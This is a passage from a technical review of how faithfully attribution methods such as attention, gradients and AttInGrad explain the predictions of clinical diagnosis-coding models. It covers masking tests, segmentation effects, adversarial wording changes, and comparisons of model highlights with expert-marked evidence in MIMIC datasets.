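| Phrase "nonischemic cardiomyopathy" | "EF 25%" | The measurement still suggests a weak heart |
| Whole sentence | Nothing | The test can't separate the diagnosis from the measurement |

The first row assumes a tokenizer that splits "nonischemic" after "non". Such splits are common, and their frequency depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Huang and colleagues measured 1.35 tokens per word for the encoder in PLM-ICD, whose vocabulary came from biomedical text, and 1.60 for two encoders that inherited a general-purpose vocabulary. A test that removes single tokens will therefore break up more medical words in some models than in others, which is another reason not to compare the models' scores directly.

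Masking all the pieces of a word together avoids broken words, but the meaning of some words depends on the words nearby. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the tester masks "valve area" a few words away, the remaining "MS" may start to count as evidence for multiple sclerosis.

Whether a model sees the numbers in a note depends on how its developers prepared the text. Huang and colleagues used the preprocessing of Mullenbach and colleagues, which drops tokens without letters, so their PLM-ICD could not use a value such as 25. In the version that Edin and colleagues tested, tokens with neither letters nor digits, such as punctuation and line breaks, made up 32.2% of the test notes. About a third of the tokens that a random baseline removes for that model are therefore of this kind, which makes the baseline easier to beat. Removing random words,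 or random medical terms from the same note, would be a fairer comparison.

Attribution methods score tokens, so a test on larger units, such as phrases or sentences, also needs a rule for combining the scores. Adding them favours long units. A 40-token sentence with 0.01 per token totals 0.40 and outranks a three-token phrase with 0.10 per token, which totals 0.30. Averaging ranks the phrase first instead. For methods such as InputXGrad, whose scores can't be negative, filler tokens can never lower a sentence's total.

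Phrases are probably the best unit for highlights meant to guide a coder, provided each phrase includes its negation and qualifiers. Whole words are easier to identify automatically, and removing them whole at least avoids changing "nonischemic" to "ischemic". Whatever the unit, a comparison should remove equal amounts of text, because ten sentences contain far more evidence than ten words.

### Long notes in short segments

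For many codes, only a few of a note's tokens matter, so how a method ranks the rest barely affects its faithfulness score. Notes are also so long that models have to divide or shorten them, which can interfere with the test.

PLM-ICD divides a note strictly by position. With segments of $c$ tokens, segment $i$ is

$$s_i = \{t_j : c\,i \le j < c\,(i+1)\}$$

Huang and colleagues set $c$ to 128. If "heart" is token 127 and "failure" is token 128, counting from zero, the boundary falls between them, and the encoder never processes them together.

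If a segment boundary falls between "heart" and "failure", deleting any earlier token moves "failure" into the same segment as "heart", while masking that token does not. In a 2,000-token note split into 128-token segments, deleting one token from the first segment moves the first token of each of the 15 later segments into the segment before it. This may change the diagnosis code's probability, and the test would attribute the change to the deleted token, even if it was a comma. Deleting 64 tokens from the first segment moves half of the tokens in most later segments into the segment before. Deleting all 128 keeps the contents of each later segment together, one segment earlier.

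This follows from the formula, but its practical effect may be small. When Huang and colleagues trained PLM-ICD with segments of 32 tokens, which creates four times as many boundaries, micro F1 on their validation notes dropped only from 59.6% to 57.8%. Because this score is an average, results for individual codes could still have changed a lot.

Deletion also causes a problem when a note is longer than the model's input limit. PLM-ICD reads only the first 3,072 tokens. If a note has 3,500 tokens and the tester deletes 100 of the first 3,072, the model will read the next 100 as well. Those might contain the final list of diagnoses, so the probability could rise even though the test was meant to remove evidence. Masking avoids this problem too, because it doesn't shorten the note.

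Words beyond the cut-off can't influence the model, so no faithful highlight can include them, even if a coder would look there first. A short limit can also severely reduce performance. Huang and colleagues report that LAAT's micro F1 fell from 57.5% to 47.3% when it read 512 words instead of up to 4,000. Differences between longer limits matter little on average. According to Gan and colleagues, the 2023 benchmark of coding models found almost the same performance with 4,000 words as with 2,500. Most notes are shorter than that, so we can't infer much from this result about codes whose evidence comes late in the longest notes.

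Segmentation makes sufficiency tests even stranger. A 2,000-token note fills 16 segments, so keeping only the top five tokens leaves at least 11 segments with only mask tokens. Because each code's attention weights must still add up to 1, much of the resulting summary may come from the encoder's output for these fully masked segments.

### Small changes in wording

Replacing words avoids leaving blank text and can also test whether an explanation stays the same after a slight rewording. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) searched for small substitutions that would change a model's attributions as much as possible without changing its predicted labels.

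Their program first ranks words by how strongly they affect the attributions. For each word, a masked language model proposes replacements that fit the context. The program keeps the replacement that changes the attributions most, provided the predicted labels stay the same. It could change at most 0.5% of the words in a MIMIC-III summary, or about 12 words out of 2,500, and at most 5% in the other two datasets.

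For a text $s$ and an altered version $\tilde{s}$, they define the robustness constant as

$$r(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\left[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\right]}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two lists of attribution scores, based on their cosine similarity. The denominator is the distance in meaning between the two texts, measured with a model trained to score the similarity of clinical sentences. A high value means a small change in meaning produced a large change in the explanation.

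The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original and altered attributions for models with ordinary training. A value of 1 means the scores kept the same proportions, and 0 means the two sets of scores had no overall similarity.

| Dataset | Gradient | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Cancer research abstracts | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
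| MIMIC-III, 50 commonest codes | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Ivankay and colleagues call all three datasets multi-label, but each drug review has only one rating. On MIMIC-III, the original and altered notes had an average similarity in meaning of 0.82 to 0.88. The robustness constant was 2.8 for integrated gradients and 0.94 for attention.

Attention appears much more stable in a comparison that favours it. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine between two sets of them can't fall below zero. Even two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. A similarity of 0.70 is therefore weaker evidence of stability for attention than the same value would be for a method that also gives negative scores.

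For the multi-label results, Ivankay and colleagues added up the attributions for all the predicted codes in a note before comparing them, so the figures don't show which code's explanation changed. They also required only that the set of predicted codes stay the same, so the codes' probabilities could still have changed by a large amount.

A replacement word can fit the context and still change the meaning. In one drug review, "blood sugar control" became "blood pressure control". The new sentence reads naturally, but it concerns a different disease, so a faithful explanation might have to change.

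They also trained models to keep their attributions stable under such substitutions. On the cancer abstracts, this raised the similarity for integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.65, but F1 on unaltered texts fell from 0.82 to 0.73. They didn't test this training on MIMIC-III. On that dataset, a simpler form, which trains the model on altered texts chosen to cause wrong predictions, left the similarity for integrated gradients at 0.00.

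When attributions differ greatly between two slightly different notes, the explanation for one is a poor guide to the explanation for the other. Both explanations may still be faithful, because the model may have switched to different evidence, as Ju and colleagues demonstrated with film reviews. Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only robustness and assumed that the attributions reflected the model's behaviour to some extent.

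One way to check is to test both highlights, A from the original note and B from the altered one, on both versions. If A has a comprehensiveness of about 0.60 on both versions and B only 0.20, the model still relies on the words in A, and B is the faulty explanation. If A scores 0.60 on the original and 0.15 on the altered note, while B does the reverse, the model probably relies on different words in each version, and both highlights may be accurate.

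## Which attribution methods are most faithful on medical coding models?

No attribution method has scored best on both usual tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the fullest comparison, Edin and colleagues got the best comprehensiveness from AttInGrad, a new method that multiplies attention by gradients, and the best sufficiency from ordinary gradient methods. Attention alone, the usual source of highlights since CAML, did worse than AttInGrad on both tests. The comparison covers one model design and data from one hospital, and includes no faithfulness scores for LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

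### The dispute over attention

CAML uses attention weights to find the few words that mattered most for each code. A physician judged how informative those words were, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this use of attention in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on a range of text tasks, including the MIMIC-III diabetes and anaemia tasks that Madsen and colleagues later used for Recursive ROAR. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of leaving out single words. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute very different weights with almost no change in the prediction. Notes of patients with diabetes were a partial exception, apparently because a few words indicate the diagnosis very strongly.

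In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in order of importance until the model's decision changed. Ranking the weights by gradient, or by attention times gradient, usually changed the decision after fewer removals than ranking them by size.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe, one of CAML's designers, and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the replacement weights separately for each text, and that no trained model had produced them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the original weights were still more useful for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

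This evidence doesn't establish whether attention is faithful in a particular coding model, and its faithfulness may vary by diagnosis. In the Recursive ROAR tests, attention did well on diabetes but was barely better than chance on anaemia.

### First tests on medical codes

At least two studies had assessed the faithfulness of explanations in medical coding, in some form, before Edin and colleagues wrote that none had. Van Aken and colleagues (2022) presented ProtoPatient in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*. The model predicts diagnoses by comparing a patient's text with typical patients for each diagnosis, and they tested the faithfulness of the words it highlights. Li and colleagues point out that this evaluation covered only three disease codes and compared ProtoPatient with after-the-fact explanation methods, not with other coding models. Three codes are a narrow basis for conclusions,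 because the results for diabetes and anaemia differed so much.

In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained a simple student model to imitate a coding model and used the student's weights as the explanation. They judged faithfulness by how closely the student's predictions matched the original's. White's results showed that a close match is weak evidence about which words the original model used. Kim and colleagues (2022) also trained a linear student, and according to Edin and colleagues, its explanations were no better than attention.

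### Five ways to train one model

Edin and colleagues used a variant of PLM-ICD. The original sometimes crashed during training, so they replaced its label-wise attention with standard cross-attention, which still gives every code its own weights over the tokens. The variant was slightly more accurate, with a micro F1 of 60.0% on MIMIC-III compared with 59.5% for the original.

They trained the model in five ways. Three of these aim to make it robust, in the hope that it will rely less on irrelevant words.

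| Training | What it adds to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing |
| Supervised | A penalty when the attention weights differ from evidence that professional coders marked |
| Input gradient regularisation | A penalty on how fast the error changes when the token vectors change slightly |
| Projected gradient descent | Practice on token vectors with a little noise, chosen to make the error as large as possible |
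| Token masking | A further round of training on notes with about 90% of the input masked |

For token masking, a program first searches for a mask $M$ that keeps as little of the note $X$ as possible without changing the predictions much. It minimises

$$\lVert M \rVert_1 + \beta \,\lVert f(X) - f(X_M) \rVert_1$$

where $X_M$ is the masked note and $\beta$ sets how much a change in the predictions counts. The model then learns to make its original predictions from what remains.

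The study trained ten models per scheme, each with a different random seed, for a total of fifty. The schemes were almost equally accurate, with average micro F1 between 67.5% and 68.1% on the test notes. The test set had only 61 notes, with about 14 codes each, because the study also measured overlap with marked evidence. The faithfulness tests alone could have used far more notes.

### Attention times gradient

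AttInGrad came from the observation that attention and InputXGrad often made different mistakes. It multiplies their scores, so a token needs support from both to rank highly. For code $\ell$ and token $n$, the score is

$$s_{\ell,n} = a_{\ell,n} \cdot \left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial p_\ell}{\partial x_n} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $a_{\ell,n}$ is the attention weight and $x_n$ is the token's vector before it enters the encoder. $\odot$ denotes multiplying two vectors element by element, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. The second factor is InputXGrad.

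To see what the multiplication can do, suppose a diabetes note has a line break just after "metformin", and the encoder has stored some information about the drug at the line break's position.

| Token | Attention | InputXGrad | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| "metformin" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| "aspirin" | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.0035 |

Attention ranks the line break first. InputXGrad and AttInGrad both rank "metformin" first, but "aspirin" is close behind with InputXGrad and far behind with AttInGrad. AttInGrad can't correct every error. If the attention weight on "metformin" were only 0.05, its product would be 0.020 and the line break would again rank first.

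Like InputXGrad, AttInGrad never gives negative scores, so a high score for "denies" in "denies chest pain" would look like support for the chest-pain code.

Multiplication also concentrates the scores on fewer tokens. Edin and colleagues measured an entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.28 for AttInGrad, 0.50 for attention and 0.74 for InputXGrad. This doesn't affect comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but in software that shades words by score, it would make AttInGrad's highlights look more decisive, whether or not they are faithful.

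### Different winners on the two tests

The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten seeds for the model with standard training. AttGrad is Serrano and Smith's product of attention and its gradient.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |
| Attention | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
| AttGrad | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
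| DeepLift | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| InputXGrad | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Random | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |

Every method beats random scores by a wide margin. Attention rollout is clearly the worst of the real methods.

The scores are easier to picture as token counts. Each is an average over the first 100 steps, so if a code's probability vanished all at once, a comprehensiveness of 0.86 would mean that it vanished when the 15th token was masked. For InputXGrad's 0.75, it would be the 26th. If the probability also returned all at once, the sufficiency scores would mean that it returned after 17 tokens with InputXGrad, 22 with AttInGrad and 29 with attention. Real probabilities change more gradually, so these counts only indicate the scale of the differences. The scores also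 cover more text than most software would highlight for one code, and the methods could rank differently on their top three or four words.

With all five ways of training, AttInGrad had the highest comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency was better than attention's but worse than that of the three gradient methods. Edin and colleagues describe this shortfall as slight, but with standard training AttInGrad trails InputXGrad on sufficiency by 0.05 and leads attention by 0.07. These gaps are similar enough that it would be odd to count the lead as an improvement and dismiss the shortfall.

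AttInGrad's 0.04 lead over attention in comprehensiveness is less certain, because it is only half of attention's standard deviation across seeds. The lead is less likely to be due to chance because it appears across training schemes, but the schemes are not fully independent evidence, since the models with token masking started from the finished standard models.

Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of reversal, so the better method depends on the use. An engineer who wants to know which words a prediction depends on has reason to start with AttInGrad. The gradient methods have a small advantage for a coder who wants a few words that support the code, but that result comes from notes that were almost entirely blank.

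Repetition in the notes might explain the split. As in the OR model, a ranking scores better on comprehensiveness if it puts every mention of a diagnosis near the top, and better on sufficiency if it soon moves on to other evidence. Attention may rank repeated mentions higher than gradients do, but Edin and colleagues didn't test this.

Perturbation methods are missing from the table because Edin and colleagues found them too slow. They ran LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion on a single trained model and measured only the overlap with marked evidence. Occlusion need not have been excluded for its speed. Masking each token of a 2,000-token note once takes 2,000 runs for all the codes together, while testing one method's faithfulness on 14 codes takes about 2,800. Occlusion might well have done best on comprehensiveness, since it measures the effect of masking tokens directly, though it assigns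 no importance to a diagnosis that the note repeats.

### Attention on punctuation

Edin and colleagues found that attention and AttInGrad often gave high scores to tokens with no letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. These make up about a third of the tokens in the test notes but only 5.8% of the tokens that coders marked as evidence. They are common partly because MIMIC-III puts brackets and asterisks around the placeholders for names and dates. A hospital's own notes wouldn't have these marks, so the problem could be smaller there, or attention could give high scores to other uninformative tokens instead.

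The problem was worse for some seeds than for others. Among the ten models with standard training, attention had lower comprehensiveness in those where it ranked more punctuation among the top five tokens. InputXGrad showed no such relationship, and its comprehensiveness hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.01 compared with 0.08 for attention. So two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ a great deal in how well their attention weights explain them.

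Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about a passage at the positions of uninformative tokens, and that the final attention layer reads it from there. Training rewards correct codes regardless of where the encoder stores the information, so one training run may leave the meaning of "metformin" at the drug's own position while another moves it to the next line break.

This explanation fits the results and suggests why AttInGrad helps. InputXGrad follows the calculation back through the encoder to the original token, so multiplying attention by it should lower the scores of tokens that only store information from elsewhere. To check whether this was the whole benefit, Edin and colleagues set the scores of all punctuation to zero. This raised attention's F1 overlap with the marked evidence from 36.5% to 40.2%, and AttInGrad's from 41.5% to 42.4%. AttInGrad still scored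 higher, so it must do more than filter out punctuation. Because the check used marked evidence, it measures plausibility, and the effect on comprehensiveness could be different.

Even ten random seeds may be too few to compare training schemes by their attention highlights. In a second experiment with 242 test notes, input gradient regularisation produced much better attention highlights than in the first. Edin and colleagues attributed the improvement to chance, because none of the ten new models was an outlier.

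A developer can use this variation by training several models and keeping one whose explanations score well. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *The Anatomy of Evidence*. They reused the fifty models with AttInGrad and chose one supervised and one unsupervised model for closer analysis, based on explanation metrics. The selected model's score will also be partly luck, so the developer should measure it again on new notes.

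### Comparing the training schemes

Edin and colleagues also compare combinations of model and attribution method. AttInGrad on a model with token masking had a sufficiency of 0.18, while attention on the supervised model had 0.42 (lower is better). They present this as a clear advantage over the supervised approach, which needs expensive evidence annotations.

The comparison changes both the model and the attribution method, but other results in the appendix make it possible to separate their effects.

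| Sufficiency (lower is better) | Attention | AttInGrad | InputXGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Token masking | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Input gradient regularisation | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Switching from attention to AttInGrad improves the supervised model's score by 0.08 and the token-masking model's by 0.06. The attribution method therefore accounts for between a quarter and a third of the full 0.24 gap, and the change of model accounts for the rest.

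That larger part is weak evidence about explanations, because nobody normalised the scores. The supervised model does worse than the standard one with all three methods in the table, which suggests that its predictions suffer more when most of a note is masked, but its highlights need not be less faithful. In the same paper, Edin and colleagues question two earlier studies for comparing raw AOPC scores between models, an objection that also applies to their own comparison.

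Token masking may have another advantage on the sufficiency test, because the model was trained on notes with most of their content masked and the test uses similar notes. But models with input gradient regularisation did at least as well on sufficiency without training on masked notes, so familiarity with such notes can't be the only way to get a low score.

Ranking attribution methods within a model is much more reliable than comparing scores between models, because normalisation usually changes the ranking little. The link between punctuation and comprehensiveness does depend on comparing models, since each seed produces a different model. But InputXGrad's scores were almost constant across the same ten models, so large differences in the possible range of scores are unlikely to explain the link.

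Whether the ranking holds for other coding models is unknown. Edin and colleagues warn that attention and AttInGrad may behave differently in models whose final layer has several sets of attention weights per code or lets information bypass the attention.

### Keeping or removing the most attended words

Li and colleagues tested attention on CAML, LAAT and the original PLM-ICD. They ran each model on only the most attended tokens, or on the text with those tokens removed, and measured the precision of its top-ranked codes against the hospital's record. The table gives the precision of the top eight codes, in per cent, for models that cover all codes.

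| Model and database | Full note | Only the top 200 tokens | Without the top 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, MIMIC-III | 70.8 | 45.7 | 33.0 |
| LAAT, MIMIC-III | 74.4 | 65.6 | 21.5 |
| PLM-ICD, MIMIC-III | 73.1 | 66.9 | 45.7 |
| CAML, MIMIC-IV | 66.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| LAAT, MIMIC-IV | 69.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| PLM-ICD, MIMIC-IV | 69.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 |

The 200 most attended tokens make up only about 11% to 16% of the text but contain much of the information that LAAT and PLM-ICD need. Without them, LAAT loses more than 70% of its precision. Li and colleagues report no results for random tokens, but removing a random sixth of a note would be unlikely to reduce precision as much. Attention in these models therefore identifies useful text, at least when the highlighted text is as long as a paragraph.

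The experiment tests only attention, so it can't show whether another method would do better. It compares models, and the lack of normalised scores matters most for that comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD loses less than LAAT because its pretraining helps it use whatever text remains. That is plausible, but less faithful attention would also produce a smaller loss, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

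CAML may also be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to attention. Li and colleagues appear to have deleted tokens without replacing them, since they kept one token whenever a removal would have emptied the note. In a text of 200 scattered tokens, most neighbouring tokens in CAML's windows come from different sentences.

It is also unclear how they combined the attention rankings, since each code has its own. For PLM-ICD, keeping 200 tokens left about 13% of a MIMIC-IV note and keeping 400 left about 25%, so they can't have pooled 200 different tokens for each of sixteen codes. They may have merged the rankings into one list or made a separate shortened note for each code. If they merged the rankings, the results would have the same limits as any whole-note score.

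The paper's text and appendix give different figures for the precision PLM-ICD loses with 200 tokens. The text gives a loss of 10% for the 50 most common codes and 25% for all codes, but the appendix shows the larger loss for the common codes. On MIMIC-IV, precision falls from 69.8% to 63.1% for all codes, a relative loss of 10%, and from 65.4% to 49.7% for the common codes, a relative loss of 24%.

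The loss for the common codes looks like a measurement error. With 90% of the tokens kept, precision drops from 65.4% to 52.2%, while micro F1 only drops from 73.4% to 73.1% and AUC is practically unchanged. Such a large drop in precision would be hard to produce without changing the other measures. The drop would make sense if the full notes were scored on their top five codes and the shortened notes on their top eight, because a patient with only a few of the 50 codes can't have eight correct predictions.

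Micro F1 avoids this problem. Keeping only 200 tokens lowers PLM-ICD's micro F1 by 4% on the common codes and 20% on all codes. The larger drop on all codes agrees with the paper's text and would be expected if rare codes depend on details that a short extract leaves out.

CAML's results on MIMIC-IV need similar caution. Its precision is 62.2% in a test that keeps almost 96% of the tokens, yet 65.5% in another that keeps only 90%. The cause is unknown, and it may also explain the surprising result in the table, that CAML does better without its most attended tokens than with them alone. Li and colleagues also trained each model with a single random seed, which is a limitation because attention varied so much between seeds in the experiments by Edin and colleagues.

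### Looking inside the token vectors

If the encoder stores medical information in empty words, another option is to find out what each position contains. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, give the example of the word "and", which attention highlighted for a code for infection of a surgical wound. They used a technique called dictionary learning, which breaks each token's vector $x$ into a few recurring components:

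$$x \approx \sum_i f_i h_i$$

Each $h_i$ is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept, and $f_i$ is the strength of that concept in the token. Most strengths are zero. In the vector for "and", the method found a component related to wounds that do not heal.

To test whether PLM-ICD uses a component, Wu and colleagues subtract it and rerun the rest of the model:

$$\tilde{x} = x - f_i h_i$$

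This test resembles comprehensiveness, but it removes one concept from a token and leaves the others in place. It then compares the fall in the most likely code's probability with the total change in all the other codes, a form of off-target change. The paper's method, AutoCodeDL, applies this to the tokens that attention highlights. It caused large falls in the most likely code's probability with little effect on the other codes, and it beat all the alternatives on the ratio of the two changes.

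A good ratio doesn't always mean a good explanation, because the ratio penalises evidence that two codes share, such as "diabetic nephropathy". The result also depends on the output layer. Wu and colleagues describe the probabilities as coming from a softmax. In that case, the total change in the other codes' probabilities could never be smaller than the fall in the target code's probability. The sigmoids that PLM-ICD usually uses don't impose this limit.

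In another experiment, the researchers examined common words such as "and" that attention had ranked as highly relevant to a code. For 91% of these words, the code was among the ten most closely linked to at least one strong component of the word's vector, a higher share than with any of the simpler ways of splitting the vectors. This supports the idea that attention ranks words with little meaning of their own highly because the encoder has stored relevant information in their vectors.

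However, the figure is probably inflated. A word can have several strong components, each linked to ten codes, so there are many chances of a match. These links also seem to come from the same notes as the test words.

Even a perfect dictionary would provide different information from a highlight. It can show that the vector for "and" contains information about a wound, but not which words in the note put it there, so a coder would still have to find the passage. It might be more useful to an engineer, since a component for a clinic's name would be suspicious wherever it appeared.

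*DILA* (2024) builds the dictionary into the model. A sparse table links the dictionary's components to codes, so an engineer can read which concepts the model associates with each code. The model calculates its attention weights from this table, which makes the links part of the prediction rather than a later reconstruction. But the attention weights still belong to positions in the encoded note, so highlights based on them need the same tests as CAML's.

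### Highlights from language models

A highlight can also come from a separate language model. Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a note and one of the note's codes and asked for the passages that supported the code. Gemini has no access to PLM-ICD's computation, so the passages it selects show why the code might be right, not how PLM-ICD reached its prediction. If PLM-ICD assigned the diabetes code because of the Larkfield Clinic's name, Gemini would still select "metformin".

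Li and colleagues then used Gemini's passages to train a tagger, which marks words in the note and labels them with a code. The system assigns a code only if it has tagged something with it, so the tagged words have a direct role in the prediction. On the 50 most common codes, its micro F1 was 67.8%, close to the 68.2% of a PLM-ICD model that they trained for comparison. Its macro F1 was much lower than PLM-ICD's, at 53.5% compared with 61.1%.

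Tagged words may not be a complete explanation. For example, the tagger may mark "metformin" only because the clinic's name appears in the same sentence, and the highlight wouldn't show that. Li and colleagues tested the faithfulness of attention but not of these tags. A tester could check the tags by masking everything around a tagged phrase and seeing whether the tag remains.

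## Can evidence that clinicians find convincing be taken as faithful?

Evidence that clinicians find convincing cannot be taken as faithful. A clinician who accepts a highlight has judged that the words support the code, but the model may have assigned the code for some other reason. Much of the research on explainable coding scores highlights by how well they match evidence that experts marked, which measures plausibility. The score can be useful to a hospital, but it depends heavily on what the experts chose to mark, and it can rise without the highlights becoming more faithful.

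### Comparing highlights with marked evidence

Let $H$ be the tokens that the software highlights for a code and $E$ the tokens that an expert marked for the same code. The usual scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|H \cap E|}{|H| + |E|}$$

A stricter version, exact span match, counts a phrase only if the highlight starts and ends where the expert's marking does, so highlighting "peptic" does not count when the expert marked "peptic ulcer disease".

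*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) was the first public dataset of text evidence for medical codes. Professional coders marked 3,934 spans of text in 302 hospital charts from MIMIC-III. They marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify each code, because coders normally stop looking once they have that. A separate team, which codes for doctors' fees, was told to mark all the evidence and marked 5,563 spans in 52 of those charts.

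Li and colleagues built a second dataset, RD-IV-10, from 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They compare the two as follows.

| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 354 | 150 |
| Marked spans per document | 14.10 | 35.94 |
| Codes with evidence per document | 11.57 | 14.82 |
| Tokens per span | 2.13 | 5.44 |
| Overlap with the hospital's codes, all codes | 37.00% | 93.15% |
| Overlap with the hospital's codes, 50 commonest | 14.59% | 83.88% |

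The low overlap for MDACE matters because classifiers learn from the hospital's codes. When Li and colleagues scored PLM-ICD on the same hospital stays, the precision of its top eight predictions was 78% against the hospital's codes and 55% against MDACE's. The MDACE coders coded each chart from scratch under newer rules, and more than 37% of the stays had no operative notes from which to code procedures.

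The high overlap for RD-IV-10 is less impressive than it looks because its annotators received the hospital's codes and looked for text to support them. They could drop a code but not add one. Annotators who have to find support for a given code may also accept weak support. For example, the annotations for long-term use of anticoagulants include "aspirin" and "Plavix", which are antiplatelet drugs and belong under other codes.

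Experts also disagree about what to mark. One annotator with a medical degree marked all of RD-IV-10, and a second marked some of the codes in 13 notes. Their agreement was 53% by token F1 and 32% by span F1, so a highlighter that agreed with one annotator as well as the other annotator did would still appear to get about half the tokens wrong.

For MDACE, *Code Like Humans* (2025) cites agreement of 0.97 and 0.96 for the two teams of coders, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Those figures were measured after the coders had discussed their disagreements and a supervisor had settled the rest. Before that, agreement was 0.53 for the hospital team and 0.24 for the fee team, on three charts each.

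### One mention out of several

Suppose a note mentions hypertension three times and the coder marks only the first mention. The table shows how four highlights would score.

| Highlight | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, ignoring position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three mentions | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second and third mentions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Lisinopril", a blood pressure drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

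If the model uses all three mentions, a faithful highlight loses half its score because the coder, to save time, did not mark them all. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report scores that ignore position and accept any matching string. This fixes the problem for exact repeats but creates a smaller one, since "hr" for "hour" can then match "hr" for "heart rate".

Ignoring position doesn't help when the note repeats the evidence in different words. In one MDACE chart, annotators marked only "plavix 75mg" as evidence for long-term antiplatelet use. The chart's discharge medications also include clopidogrel, the generic name for Plavix, but a model that highlighted "clopidogrel" instead would score zero.

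Marking more of the evidence reduces these errors, but two teams may still choose different words. Beckh and colleagues looked at notes that both MDACE teams had coded and found 331 codes in common. The hospital team's evidence was a subset of the fee team's supposedly complete evidence for only 55 of these codes. That count includes only strict subsets, so it may leave out cases where the teams marked exactly the same words.

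### Gemini against the coding models

Li and colleagues used RD-IV-10 to compare the attention of three coding models with passages that language models selected. They prompted the language models with one code at a time. For the coding models, they took the 200 tokens with the most attention. The table shows F1 in per cent on 64 notes.

| Source of the highlight | Token F1 | Token F1, ignoring position | Exact span F1 |
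|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1 | 37.3 | 21.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 27.8 | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| LAAT attention | 5.0 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 4.3 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| CAML attention | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.1 |

The size of the gap owes a lot to the choice of 200 tokens. The annotators marked about 13 tokens per code. Across the 64 notes, PLM-ICD's highlights contained 173,633 tokens and the marked evidence 12,517, so even a highlight that included every marked token would have scored

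$$\frac{2 \times 12{,}517}{173{,}633 + 12{,}517} = 13.4\%$$

Cheng and colleagues tested the attention of a different coding model on MDACE. It reached a token F1 of 36.2%, with the cut-off tuned on other annotated notes.

Gemini still has a real advantage. It selected 27,639 tokens and found 51.5% of the marked ones, while PLM-ICD selected six times as many and found 31.8%. In another experiment, limited to the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's attention scored 8.1% with 50 tokens per code, and Gemini scored 29.4%.

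None of this is evidence that Gemini's passages explain PLM-ICD, since Gemini had no access to the coding model. It would return the same passages for the same codes even if the codes had been assigned at random.

Prompting can also make evidence passages much more plausible without any change to a coding model. When Li and colleagues added examples of human annotations from five notes to Gemini's prompt, its token F1 for hypertension rose from 27.0% to 53.8%.

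Passages that clinicians find convincing can be very good evidence for the codes. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), human judges found 96.8% of 4,645 spans extracted by a language model plausible. To test whether a classifier relied on such a passage, one would have to mask it and rerun the classifier.

### How close the coding models come

Beckh and colleagues argue that F1 is a poor guide to whether a highlight helps a coder, who often needs only to know where to look. They tested two of the models from Edin and colleagues' study, one trained with marked evidence and one without, on 61 discharge summaries with 586 pieces of evidence. AttInGrad supplied the highlights. They sorted the results into five groups:

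| Match | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact | The highlight and the marked evidence are the same |
| Proximate | The highlight touches every marked phrase, and its other tokens are within ten tokens of one |
| Partial | There is some overlap, but the highlight misses a phrase or strays further away |
| None | No marked token is in the highlight |
| Empty | No token scored high enough for the software to highlight it |

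The model trained with marked evidence found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. This is a lenient test, but two of the researchers also read the highlights with no match and judged that 46% of this model's and 53% of the other model's meant the same as the marked evidence. These percentages are rough because the two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and compared the strings without their context.

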